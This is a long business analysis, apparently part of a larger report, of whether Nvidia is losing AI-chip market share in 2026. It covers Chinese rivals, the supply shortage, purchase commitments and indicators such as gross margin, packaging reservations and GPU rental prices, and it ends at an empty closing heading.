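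### What holds Chinese production back

Huawei can't use TSMC, so it relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so SMIC has to make fine circuits with older machines in more steps, which costs more and produces more faulty dies.

Memory is the other bottleneck. The United States barred exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Chinese accelerator makers have since drawn on stockpiles while domestic suppliers, including Huawei itself, develop their own memory.

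Part of Huawei's recent growth may have come from a stockpile of dies too. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei before discovering who the real customer was. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. Huawei would need SMIC to replace that supply to keep its shipments growing.

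Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimated that it has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack and uses about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the power bill matters less there than in America. But each system uses more than five times as many accelerators as Nvidia's, and Huawei is short of accelerators.

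### Was it competition or protection?

Nvidia's sales in China followed decisions in Washington and Beijing much more closely than improvements in Chinese chips. Sales stopped when Washington banned the H20 and stayed near zero after it allowed the chip again, because Beijing opposed the purchases. When both governments let some H200s through, Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion of them in three months, even though Nvidia had announced that chip in 2023 and Huawei had newer products on sale.

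Competition still mattered, but American export rules made it easier for Nvidia's rivals by keeping its best chips out of China. Huawei would have struggled to sell a chip slower than the H100 to customers who could buy an H100 or a Rubin, but its chips had a clear advantage over the H20 in computing speed.

### Would the rivals keep the share if Nvidia returned?

Chinese makers have their best chance in inference. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, argues that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all", and that Nvidia would face tougher competition even if Washington eased its rules, because developers are adapting their software to Chinese hardware (Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). The article appeared in the state-backed Global Times, which has reason to promote self-reliance, but the point about software is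 sound. A company that has paid to move its models from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, would have to pay again to move back, so Huawei would benefit from the same switching costs that protect Nvidia elsewhere.

Chinese buyers also have to plan for further policy changes. Between April 2025 and November 2026 they lost access to the H20, regained it, gained access to the H200 and lost that too. Even a company that prefers Nvidia's chips has good reason to keep a second supplier whose products Washington can't suddenly cut off. Some analysts expect Chinese accelerators to supply 90% of the home market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

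By July 2026, domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent failures and gone back to Nvidia for training. Smuggling is further evidence that buyers prefer Nvidia's chips, since they wouldn't take the legal risk if a local chip worked as well.

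If both governments allowed Nvidia's current products, it would probably win back much of the training business within a year or two, while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would keep state customers and a large part of inference. Beijing is unlikely to allow that much, because it can approve imports of the Nvidia chips that Chinese factories can't yet match and stop approving them once they can.

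## Why does revenue keep rising while share falls?

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres supplied $107.6 billion of it, up 110%, according to Nvidia. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reports that the company expects $130 billion in the next quarter. Analysts had expected $109 billion for the first quarter and $125 billion for the second, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*.

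Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calculates that quarterly sales grew by $58.8 billion from a year earlier, more than the entire year-earlier quarter's sales of $57.0 billion. Blackwood adds that Nvidia didn't publish how many Vera Rubin racks it shipped or their average price, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from selling more racks and how much from charging more for each.

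A supplier can report results like these while losing market share, because its revenue also depends on how fast the whole market grows. There are also several delays between a customer's decision to buy elsewhere and any effect on the old supplier's sales.

### When a falling share reduces revenue

A supplier's revenue is the size of its market multiplied by its share:

revenue = market size × share

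A supplier's revenue is its market share times the size of the market, so revenue can rise while share falls if the market grows enough. If the market grows by a fraction g, the supplier can lose up to g/(1 + g) of its share before its revenue falls. That is half its share if the market doubles, but just under a twentieth if the market grows by 5%.

The table follows an invented market leader for six years. Each year, its share falls and the market grows more slowly. The last column gives the share that would have kept revenue level with the year before.

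| Year | Market growth | Market size | Leader's share | Leader's revenue | Share needed for level revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 90% | 90 | |
| 1 | 80% | 180 | 85% | 153 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 288 | 78% | 225 | 53% |
| 3 | 40% | 403 | 70% | 282 | 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 484 | 62% | 300 | 58% |
| 5 | 10% | 532 | 55% | 293 | 56% |
| 6 | 5% | 559 | 50% | 279 | 52% |

Revenue first falls in year five, after the leader has lost 35 points of share. In year four it reports record sales of 300, almost a third less than the 435 it would have sold with its original 90% share.

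The leader's revenue turns down because the market no longer grows fast enough to make up for its lost share. It doesn't lose share any faster that year. It loses eight points in each of years three and four, seven in year five, and five in year six. It also loses five points in year one, when revenue rises by 70%.

The leader's growth slows well before year five, from 70% to 47%, 26% and 6%. But if it had kept its 90% share, its growth would still have slowed, from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20%. Its accounts would show slowing growth either way. To detect the loss of share, a reader would also need to know how fast the market grew, and nobody publishes an agreed figure for AI chips.

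For example, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 117% from about $41 billion a year earlier (Colliander, 2026, *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*). Broadcom's AI revenue was $16.7 billion in almost the same three months, up 221% from about $5 billion. Nvidia's share of the combined total therefore fell from 89% to 84%, while its data-centre revenue more than doubled. At its old share of that total, Nvidia would have sold about $5 billion more in the quarter, but this shortfall was easy to overlook because its sales had grown by $48 billion.

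### Earning more from each gigawatt

Nvidia can also lose part of a customer's data centres and still earn more from that customer. In August Kress said that the revenue Nvidia could earn from a gigawatt of data centre had risen from about $18 billion with the Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The $40 billion covers GPUs, CPUs, networking and the Groq chips that Nvidia now sells alongside them.

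Suppose a company builds a gigawatt of AI computing capacity each year. In the first year it uses only Blackwell chips and pays Nvidia $25 billion. The next year it uses Vera Rubin for five-eighths of the new gigawatt and its own chips for the rest. Nvidia still receives $25 billion, because Vera Rubin brings in $40 billion per gigawatt, even though it has lost three-eighths of the customer's new capacity.

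The example overstates the effect somewhat. A customer pays the full $40 billion only if it buys everything Nvidia offers for the site, and many customers buy networking elsewhere. Vera Rubin also does far more computing per gigawatt than Blackwell, so Nvidia's share of the customer's computing power would fall by less than its share of the electricity. Even so, comparing Nvidia's revenue between two generations is a poor way to judge how many sites it has won or lost.

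### From a customer's decision to Nvidia's accounts

When a large customer decides to rely less on Nvidia, the decision goes through several stages before it affects Nvidia's reported revenue.

**Chip design.** SemiAnalysis estimates that a customer that wants its own chip usually needs about four years to get from development to large-scale use, though OpenAI has moved faster. In the meantime, the customer normally buys its computing power from Nvidia. A customer that buys TPUs or AMD's GPUs skips this stage.

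Customers test a new chip before they install it in bulk. Testing can take a few months, as with Meta and AMD's Helios racks, or much longer. Anthropic had used TPUs for more than two years before it committed to as many as a million.

Revenue keeps rising partly because large customers order one to three years ahead. Amazon's agreement in August to install another two million Nvidia GPUs runs until the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028, according to FactSet. If Amazon decided tomorrow that its Trainium chips could do all that work, it would still have almost two years of GPU deliveries to take or renegotiate. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia run through 2030 and total about 12 gigawatts.

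**Construction.** Huang told analysts on the same call that customers now have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years in advance. Some sites, such as OpenAI's in Ohio, are tied to one supplier long before they open. Construction delays also hold up Nvidia's rivals, so a customer that has already chosen custom chips may install them later than planned.

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers its products, often to a server maker that must still build them into machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that Nvidia may therefore book a sale before the cloud company receives anything. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to start running, about 16 million of those were running by then, and if they take two, about 12 million. CoreWeave said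 in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks.

Because Nvidia sells boards to server makers, it records revenue before cloud companies put the GPUs to use. A cloud company that wants fewer GPUs will first order fewer machines from its server maker. The server maker may spend another quarter taking delivery of boards it has already ordered, and Nvidia will keep recording those sales.

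Nvidia published its latest results 23 days after the quarter ended. If a customer cut its deliveries on the first day of that quarter, investors could have waited almost four months to see the effect. Nvidia usually files its full quarterly report, which has more detail on customers and commitments, on the day of the results. This time it said the filing would follow in "the coming weeks", according to Oreskovic.

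These stages overlap, since a customer can test chips while it builds the data centre for them, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the stages. Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to replace some of its Nvidia purchases with TPUs, but has already placed its GPU orders for 2027. The decision first reduces Nvidia's deliveries in early 2028, and Nvidia reports its February to April results in late May, about 17 months after the decision. A company that starts designing its own chip on the same day may not affect Nvidia's sales until the end of 2030.

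Nvidia's latest revenue therefore mostly reflects what customers decided in 2025 or earlier. The H20 ban appeared in the accounts much sooner because the only delay was the wait until Nvidia published its results.

### How a shortage hides what customers want

Kress said customers' forecasts in August implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next fiscal year, but she expected growth of only about 70% because the company couldn't get enough supply. She expected supply to limit sales at least until fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to about 75%, according to Kerravala. The forecast, which Huang said was the first Nvidia had given a year ahead, reflects how much the company can make.

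During a shortage, sales can stay the same even when customers' preferences change. Suppose customers want 1,000 racks from Nvidia and 500 from its rivals, but there is only enough memory and packaging to build 700 and 300. Every supplier sells out, and Nvidia has 70% of sales. A year later, customers want 800 racks from Nvidia and 700 from its rivals. If the supply of parts hasn't changed, sales are again 700 and 300. Nvidia's share of demand has fallen from 67% to 53%, but its share of sales is still 70%.

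Nvidia's share of sales could also fall while every customer still preferred Nvidia. If its rivals secured enough packaging for another 100 racks, Nvidia's share would drop to 64%. The jump in TPU shipments in the summer of 2026 may partly reflect the packaging and memory that Google and Broadcom had reserved. While every supplier is selling out, each one's share of sales must stay close to its share of the reserved parts.

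The unmet demand also protects Nvidia's revenue from defections. Its sales for the current fiscal year should be about $424 billion, the sum of three reported quarters and the forecast for the fourth. If customers want twice that next year and Nvidia can deliver 75% more, demand will be about $848 billion and supply about $742 billion. Customers could cancel $106 billion of orders, an eighth of the total, and Nvidia could still sell everything it was able to deliver. Those $106 billion of orders are nearly as much as the $115 billion of AI revenue Broadcom expects in its fiscal 2027.

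The real cushion is probably smaller, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to order more than they need. When supply catches up, those extra orders disappear along with the orders lost to competitors, and Nvidia could find it hard to tell the two apart.

The shortage goes back to at least November 2025, when Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", according to NVIDIA. If Kress is right about January 2028, Nvidia's sales will have been a weak guide to customers' preferences for more than two years.

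### The $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia gets scarce parts by promising to buy them in advance. These supply commitments are binding and have grown much faster than its sales.

| Date | Supply commitments | Nvidia's revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $57 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $116 billion |

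The October 2025 figure comes from a quarterly filing and may not cover the same contracts as the later ones. According to Jon Peddie Research, Kress said the increase to $279 billion was mainly for memory. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* gives the $390 billion total for October, and Shilov puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

In a year, the commitments have grown from slightly less than one quarter's revenue to more than three quarters' revenue. Kress told analysts in August that the largest part falls due within the first three years, and Kerravala reports that some of the agreements extend to the end of the decade.

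Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% next year, so each dollar it spends making products should bring in about $3.60 of sales. At that rate, $390 billion of parts would support roughly $1.4 trillion of sales, nearly twice what Nvidia expects to sell in all of fiscal 2028. This is only a rough guide to how much Nvidia is counting on selling, because some of the commitments are for factory capacity rather than parts.

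During a shortage, supply commitments help Nvidia keep its share, because memory promised to Nvidia isn't available to AMD or to the makers of custom chips. Nvidia's share of sales in 2027 may depend more on the memory contracts it signed in 2026 than on how Vera Rubin compares with the latest TPU.

The same contracts become a risk if customers leave. Once a company no longer expects to use parts it has promised to buy, it must immediately charge the expected loss against its profits, even if the parts won't arrive for two years. Part of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 covered such losses.

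Suppose that over the next two years several large customers each buy a little less from Nvidia than they had planned. Revenue keeps growing because the market is growing and other buyers take the chips. Then supply catches up with demand, and Nvidia concludes that it doesn't need a tenth of the parts it has promised to buy. On $390 billion of commitments, it could take a charge of up to $39 billion, about 45% of its gross profit in the latest quarter (roughly $87 billion). The accounts would show the cost of two years of reduced buying in a single quarter.

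Colliander reports that the commitments grew about fortyfold in three years, and that Nvidia's auditor had already singled out the item in January as the hardest judgement in its audit.

Several things could make the charge much smaller. Memory is less specialised than a finished chip, so Nvidia could use it in a later generation or pass it on to another buyer. Kress said in August that memory prices would rise further in 2027, so a contract signed at 2026 prices could end up below the market price. Suppliers may also agree to delay deliveries for their biggest customer. But these options work best while memory is scarce. If AI spending slowed across the industry, other buyers would have too much memory at the same time as Nvidia.

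### The extra week

Nvidia's next results will be harder to compare with the last ones because the quarter will have 14 weeks instead of 13, according to TechPowerUp. Companies that end their financial year on a particular day of the week add an extra week every five or six years to keep the year-end near the same date.

The forecast of $130 billion is 12% above last quarter's $115.8 billion, but it covers an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Revenue grew 20% in the previous quarter, so the forecast implies a sharp slowdown.

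Nvidia usually sells more than it forecasts, though. If it beat this forecast by about 7%, as it did the last one, revenue would be about $139 billion, and weekly sales would rise by about 12%.

The quarter from February to April 2027 will return to 13 weeks. If Nvidia took in $130 billion over the previous 14 weeks and its weekly sales then stayed the same, reported revenue would fall by 7%, to about $121 billion, even if it lost no customers. Price increases that Nvidia has already agreed with customers take effect in the same quarter, and would raise revenue even if it shipped no more machines. A rise or fall in reported revenue that spring would therefore be weak evidence of whether Nvidia is losing share.

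### Is Nvidia losing share at all?

According to FactSet, Kress told analysts in August that "we're growing share", arguing that Nvidia's chips run every leading AI model and that use of those models is rising fast. She gave no figure, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in the claim, but one can reasonably argue that its losses so far are too small to matter.

Spending forecasts support Kress. On the same call, she said that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending would rise about 63%, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia expects its own sales to grow by about 75%. If both forecasts are right, its revenue will grow faster than its largest customers' budgets. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose 71% in the quarter to October, about as fast as Epoch AI says their capital spending has been growing.

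Huang said sales to Nvidia's other customers, most of whom don't design chips, were growing by 100% a year. Nvidia expects neoclouds to have installed 8 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

The suppliers' own forecasts also imply only a small shift in market share. For 2026, Nvidia expects about $424 billion of revenue and Broadcom nearly $58 billion of AI revenue, and AMD's AI chips should bring in roughly $15 billion. For 2027, the figures are about $742 billion, $115 billion and $35–40 billion. Nvidia's share of the three-company total would fall from about 85% to 83%, even as its revenue grew by more than $300 billion. The comparison is loose because the companies' financial years end at different times, Nvidia's total includes some products that aren't for data centres, and the calculation leaves out Marvell and MediaTek.

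These figures are all in dollars, however, and Nvidia's share of revenue can stay nearly steady while its share of computing power falls. With TPU deliveries growing so fast, Nvidia is probably losing share of computing power but only a little share of revenue. Kress's claim and the challengers' claims could then both be fair descriptions of the market.

Nvidia could also lose share without any customer changing its mix of suppliers, if the customers that rely on it least grow fastest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share of the world total would double in about two and a half years. If, for illustration, these two got 40% of their computing power from Nvidia and everyone else got 75%, Nvidia's share of the total would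 fall from 68% to 61% as the two companies' share rose from a fifth to two-fifths.

The most useful evidence would be Nvidia's share of newly delivered computing power in each quarter of 2026, estimated the same way for every supplier. Epoch AI has estimated Google's recent deliveries, but it needs Nvidia's chip volumes or average prices to do the same for Nvidia. In October 2025, Huang gave a running total of GPUs shipped, and another total on the same basis would supply much of the missing data. If Nvidia's share fell ten percentage points in a year, that would be hard to explain without real losses to other suppliers.

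Figures on unfilled orders would show what customers want to buy, including chips they can't yet get. If Nvidia's backlog stopped growing while Google's and Broadcom's kept rising, customers would be moving to Google and Broadcom, even if all three companies still sold everything they made. No supplier publishes its backlog in enough detail for that comparison. Without it, the clearest test will come when factories can make enough chips for customers to buy the ones they prefer. Nvidia doesn't expect that before February 2028.

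## Which signs of pressure appear before revenue falls?

Until the chip shortage ends, Nvidia's revenue will show little about which supplier customers prefer. Other figures could change sooner, such as its profit on each sale, the factory capacity its rivals reserve and the price of renting its chips. Most of them also change for reasons unrelated to competition.

### Customer mix

Hyperscalers are the customers best able to replace Nvidia's chips, and their share of its sales has fallen. By Tunguz's figures, they bought 71% more in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier, while other data-centre customers bought 195% more. Working back from those growth rates gives hyperscalers about 69% of data-centre revenue a year earlier and 56% in the latest quarter.

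Measuring from the October 2025 quarter exaggerates the fall in hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. S&P Global (2026) reports that in the quarter to July 2026, hyperscale revenue rose 102% from a year earlier to $48.7 billion and other data-centre revenue rose 138% to $40.3 billion. These figures imply that the hyperscalers' share fell from 59% to 55% over the year, a fall of four points instead of thirteen. The October 2025 quarter was unusual because hyperscalers bought about $11 billion more than in the previous quarter, while everyone else bought slightly less. Some of that jump may come from Nvidia's bookkeeping, because it moved a customer from one category to the other in the summer of 2026, and that customer may not be in the same category in the figures for the two 2025 quarters.

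Nvidia's sales categories also understate how much hyperscalers use its chips. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said neoclouds were growing partly because hyperscalers were renting capacity from them to supplement their own data centres. Nvidia counts those chips as neocloud sales. If $5 billion of the latest quarter's $47.5 billion went into machines that hyperscalers rent, hyperscalers would account for 61% of data-centre revenue.

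Some of Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscale group are also exposed to custom chips. Those customers include OpenAI, which already has a chip called Jalapeño, and Anthropic, which has a chip team, although Tunguz describes the group as building no competing chips. According to Eastmoney's transcript of the November call, Kress said that leading AI developers had begun building their own data centres and would provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue this year. If Nvidia sold less to Amazon and more to OpenAI, its customer mix would look better protected from custom chips than it was.

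Hyperscalers are still buying far more than a year ago. Their share of the total fell because purchases by other customers grew faster, so the change in mix is weak evidence of lost business.

### Sales compared with customers' budgets

Comparing hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia with their capital spending is more useful because it removes the effect of their growing budgets. Nvidia sold them about $43 billion in the quarter to April, $49 billion in the quarter to July and $60 billion in the quarter to October. If their share of Nvidia's sales stays the same in the current quarter, the total for the financial year will be around $220 billion. Kress expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, so Nvidia would receive roughly 27% of their budgets. This percentage is rough because Nvidia's hyperscale category may include other companies and its financial year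 ends in January.

That percentage doesn't seem to be falling. Hyperscalers' purchases roughly kept pace with their budgets in the latest quarter. Over the latest two quarters combined, which smooths out the unusual quarter in 2025, purchases grew 84%, somewhat faster than budgets.

Nvidia's share of hyperscalers' spending should rise as Vera Rubin replaces Blackwell during 2027, if they keep the same mix of suppliers. A gigawatt of Blackwell systems costs about half of the $50 billion for a whole site, while a gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs two-thirds of the $60 billion that Huang quoted in August. If the share stayed at 27%, that would be a mild sign that other suppliers were taking some of the new capacity.

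Kress expects the five hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. If Nvidia's share of their spending fell from 27% to 24%, its sales to them would still rise 42% from this year, to a record of about $312 billion. That would be $39 billion less than if it had kept its 27% share.

Construction can distort the comparison. Hyperscalers pay for land and buildings before they buy chips, so Nvidia's share of their spending falls when they start many new sites and recovers when they fill them. When hyperscalers rent from neoclouds, the chip purchases also move out of the hyperscale category. Averaged over a year, though, the comparison is probably the best sign available from published accounts, since both numbers appear every quarter.

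### Gross margin

A supplier that cuts prices to keep customers earns a lower gross margin. Nvidia's gross margin, excluding certain accounting items, was 74.9% in the quarter to October, and TechPowerUp reports a forecast of 71–72% for the current quarter. On its November 2025 call, Nvidia said it aimed to keep its margin in the mid-70s through the next financial year despite rising costs.

A price cut or a cost increase can lower the margin, and the margin alone doesn't show which one happened. In the quarter to October, Nvidia spent about $25 to make every $100 of products it sold. At a margin of 71.5%, it would spend $28.50. Either a 13.5% rise in costs at unchanged prices or a 12% price cut at unchanged costs would produce that result.

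Kress attributed the fall to memory, and said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up about 45% of the cost of producing a B200, so a 30% rise in memory prices would raise the chip's total cost by about 13.5%. The computing marketplace Akash Network (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026 and continue rising until late 2027. Two such quarters would raise prices by 28–39%. Server memory is a different product from HBM, the type in the B200, but the same factories make both, and Nvidia's racks use both.

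Memory could therefore account for the whole expected fall. Nvidia hasn't published a breakdown, so outsiders can't rule out a small price effect.

Nvidia is also raising its prices, which is hard to reconcile with heavy discounting. Kress said increases that customers had already accepted would take effect in the quarter starting in February 2027 and lift the margin to 72–73%. Akash Network cites two news reports that prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems are rising by 15–17%. If Nvidia raised all its prices by 15% and its costs stayed at the level implied by the current forecast, its margin would go back above 75%. The lower forecast of 72–73% means that Nvidia expects costs to rise by about another 11%, or that the increases cover only part of its sales.

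Rising memory costs may help Nvidia compete with cheaper rival chips. If each chip's memory cost $1,000 more and the suppliers passed on exactly that amount, the price of a $12,000 TPU would rise by 8% and that of a $37,500 B200 by less than 3%. The TPU would still be cheaper, but by a smaller proportion.

Nvidia's margin has also fallen before without competition being the cause. Nvidia reported a drop from 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 to 72.4% in the quarter to July 2025, as Blackwell replaced Hopper. A year later the margin was back at 75.0% and revenue had doubled. The mix of products sold also affects the margin from quarter to quarter. According to Eastmoney, a favourable mix explains why the latest margin beat Nvidia's 74% forecast, even though the old H200 chips it was selling to China earned less than its other products.

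The margin will become a more useful sign of pressure when memory prices fall. If Nvidia's costs drop and its margin stays at 72%, it will be passing the savings on to customers, and competition will be the most likely reason. According to Eastmoney's summary of the November call, Nvidia is confident in its pricing but hasn't ruled out changing it in response to competitors.

### Reserved packaging and memory

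During the shortage, the packaging capacity chip designers have reserved for next year is a good guide to their sales that year. For 2026, Nvidia has reserved about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, four times as much as Broadcom and more than five times as much as AMD.

Nvidia's output could grow even as its share of TSMC's packaging capacity fell. If that share went from 60% in 2026 to 55% in 2027 while TSMC expanded capacity by half, Nvidia could package 38% more chips than in 2026, and its rivals together would have 69% more capacity. Nvidia's revenue would probably still rise sharply, so capacity reservations could show a loss of share long before its accounts did.

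The TSMC figures are also becoming less complete. Google plans to use Intel's packaging for one of its TPUs, which would reduce demand for TSMC's capacity but not the number of TPUs. Nvidia is adding suppliers too, and its November results list the packaging companies Amkor Technology and Siliconware Precision Industries among the partners that will expand production for it. A count that covers only TSMC could therefore miss part of Google's and Nvidia's growth.

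Memory is harder to track because its three main makers don't publish how they divide HBM among customers. The nearest public substitute is Nvidia's purchase commitments, which rose 40% between July and October, twice as fast as its revenue. This suggests that Nvidia is securing parts faster than it is using them, but higher memory prices inflate the total, and not all of it is for memory.

Packaging reservations show which suppliers can deliver, not which ones customers prefer. But while the shortage lasts, a shift of five or ten percentage points in packaging shares would be better evidence of a coming change in sales than anything in Nvidia's income statement.

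### Challengers' order books

Customers order AI chips far ahead, so their orders show which supplier they have chosen before any supplier records the revenue. Broadcom's AI orders in the quarter to May 2026 were nearly three times its AI revenue for that quarter. AMD and its customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of AMD's AI chips in 2027. Both figures suggest that challengers' sales will keep growing quickly.

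Nvidia has large orders from many of the same customers. Kress said that by August every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker had ordered Vera Rubin. When every supplier's orders are growing, growth in one supplier's orders shows only that the market is expanding.

Cloud companies' backlogs, the contracts that customers have signed but the companies haven't yet fulfilled, have the same problem. The industry's total rose from about $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months, Kress said in November. Nvidia presents this as future demand for its products. But a contract to rent TPUs adds as much to Google's backlog as a contract of equal value to rent GPUs, so the total is a poor guide to which chips cloud companies will buy.

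Orders can also change. Google reportedly cut its TPU plans, and buyers who fear a shortage may place the same order with two suppliers. Company targets are weaker evidence than orders, because a target such as Broadcom's for fiscal 2028 includes business that customers haven't ordered. Order books are useful because they show changes early, but orders with a reserved site and financing are stronger evidence than announcements measured in gigawatts.

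### Discounts and credit terms

Customers with a credible alternative can demand better terms from Nvidia without leaving. A discount would be an early sign of this pressure, but suppliers keep discounts private. Kress said in November that Nvidia charges customers the same prices and allocates scarce products based on whether a buyer's site and funding are ready, Eastmoney reported. The largest visible rebates come from a challenger, AMD, in the form of share warrants for OpenAI and Meta.

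Nvidia has given some customers longer to pay. Customers owed it $81.0 billion on 25 October, up from $38.5 billion in January (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). That is about 64 days of sales, compared with 60 in July and 45 in April. In August, Kress attributed the earlier increase to longer payment terms for certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings that had placed large orders for delivery over several quarters.

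Companies with strong credit can borrow cheaply and don't need Nvidia's help to pay. They are also more likely than a small neocloud to have other chips to choose from. Longer payment terms for them are therefore better evidence of customers' bargaining power than loan guarantees for weak borrowers. But the concession is small. At an annual interest rate of 5%, an extra 19 days is worth about 0.26% of the price, or $300 million on a quarter's sales. Timing could also explain part of the increase, because Nvidia was shipping more Vera Rubin racks as the quarter went on, and bills for deliveries late in the quarter were still unpaid when it ended.

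Weaker buyers' trouble raising money explains Nvidia's support for them more simply than competition does. SemiAnalysis (2026) wrote in the middle of the year that financing was becoming one of the main obstacles to building more computing capacity. Neoclouds were in such demand that some asked customers to pay up to the full value of a one-year rental in advance, yet new ones still struggled to borrow. In July, *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* (Sweezy, 2026) described Nvidia's credit support and revenue sharing, which would have made sense even without rivals because the buyers couldn't otherwise pay.

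Competition is harder to rule out in the case of the large AI developers. In June Broadcom arranged outside financing with Apollo and Blackstone for customers of its chips. In August Nvidia announced its own arrangements with those two firms and four others, which it said would raise more than $500 billion. Kress said developers were growing faster than their finances could support, which is plausible. But a developer that can finance either supplier's chips will compare the cost of the loans as well as the chips. If Nvidia began to offer longer guarantees or cheaper credit than Broadcom's lenders did, that would be a price cut, even though it wouldn't appear in Nvidia's gross margin.

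### Rental prices

Rents for Nvidia's chips should react quickly when customers leave. A company that moves its work to TPUs stops renewing its GPU rentals, and the owner may have to charge less to find another tenant. The owner would then have less reason to order new GPUs. Because customers order so far ahead, rents could fall a year or more before Nvidia's sales do.

SemiAnalysis publishes rental price indexes for Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 chips. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, combined with surveys of longer contracts. The weighting is meant to keep the index from jumping when the mix of sources changes.

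GPU rents have risen strongly over the past year. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Kress said in November that customers were renewing some contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that the B300's rent had risen more than 60% since its launch. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has rented out A100s, which date from 2020, until 2029.

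These prices show that Nvidia's chips are in demand, but not whether customers prefer them to other chips, because a shortage raises the rent on any working accelerator. The effect is stronger for the A100 because many older data centres can't supply the power that newer racks need, so their owners keep the old chips running. Comparing GPU rents with TPU rents for the same work would better show which chips customers prefer. If GPU rents fell while TPU rents held steady, customers would probably be switching. SemiAnalysis's three indexes don't allow this comparison because they cover only Nvidia's chips.

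Falling rental prices can also mislead. The H100's hourly price fell 57%, from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Nvidia's sales multiplied over the same period. Cloud companies had installed far more H100s, and Nvidia had released faster chips.

In November 2025, after a surge in supply, renting a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than renting the older H200 (Tunguz, 2026). The gap later widened to $1.80, which Tunguz links to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Supply and new AI models were enough to move prices in both directions, even without competition from other chips.

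Rents also depend on the type of contract, since customers normally pay more per hour when they can leave at any time. Akash Network gives a median on-demand price of $3.38 an hour for an H100 in August 2026, 44% above SemiAnalysis's $2.35 in March. The difference in contracts could account for some of that gap, so it doesn't show how much rents rose. Rents are a poor sign of lost share during the shortage, but could be one of the first useful signs after it.

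### Models trained on other chips

A developer that trains a leading model without Nvidia's chips has solved the hardest software problems of switching. It can move other work more easily after that, so a successful training run could come years before large orders for rival chips. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium as well as GPUs.

The success of TPUs weakens one of Huang's arguments. When an analyst asked him in August about OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, he replied that many custom chips only do inference for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's can do every stage of the work and run anywhere. That describes Jalapeño fairly well, but not TPUs. Another analyst asked how Nvidia's share of inference was changing, and Huang described the advantages of its racks without giving a figure.

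A successful model trained on another chip shows that the chip can do the job, but not how much work the developer will move to it. Google still buys Nvidia's GPUs, for example. In November Nvidia said it had expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Vera Rubin through cloud providers and was working with the company to suit future chips to Anthropic's models. Anthropic can use both more TPUs and more GPUs because its total demand is growing quickly.

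Financial ties also complicate the evidence, because Google designs its own chips and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. A leading model trained on AMD's GPUs or rented TPUs by a developer with no such tie would be stronger evidence that the alternatives could win customers on their merits. The developer's next few orders would be better evidence than the model itself.

### How the signs compare

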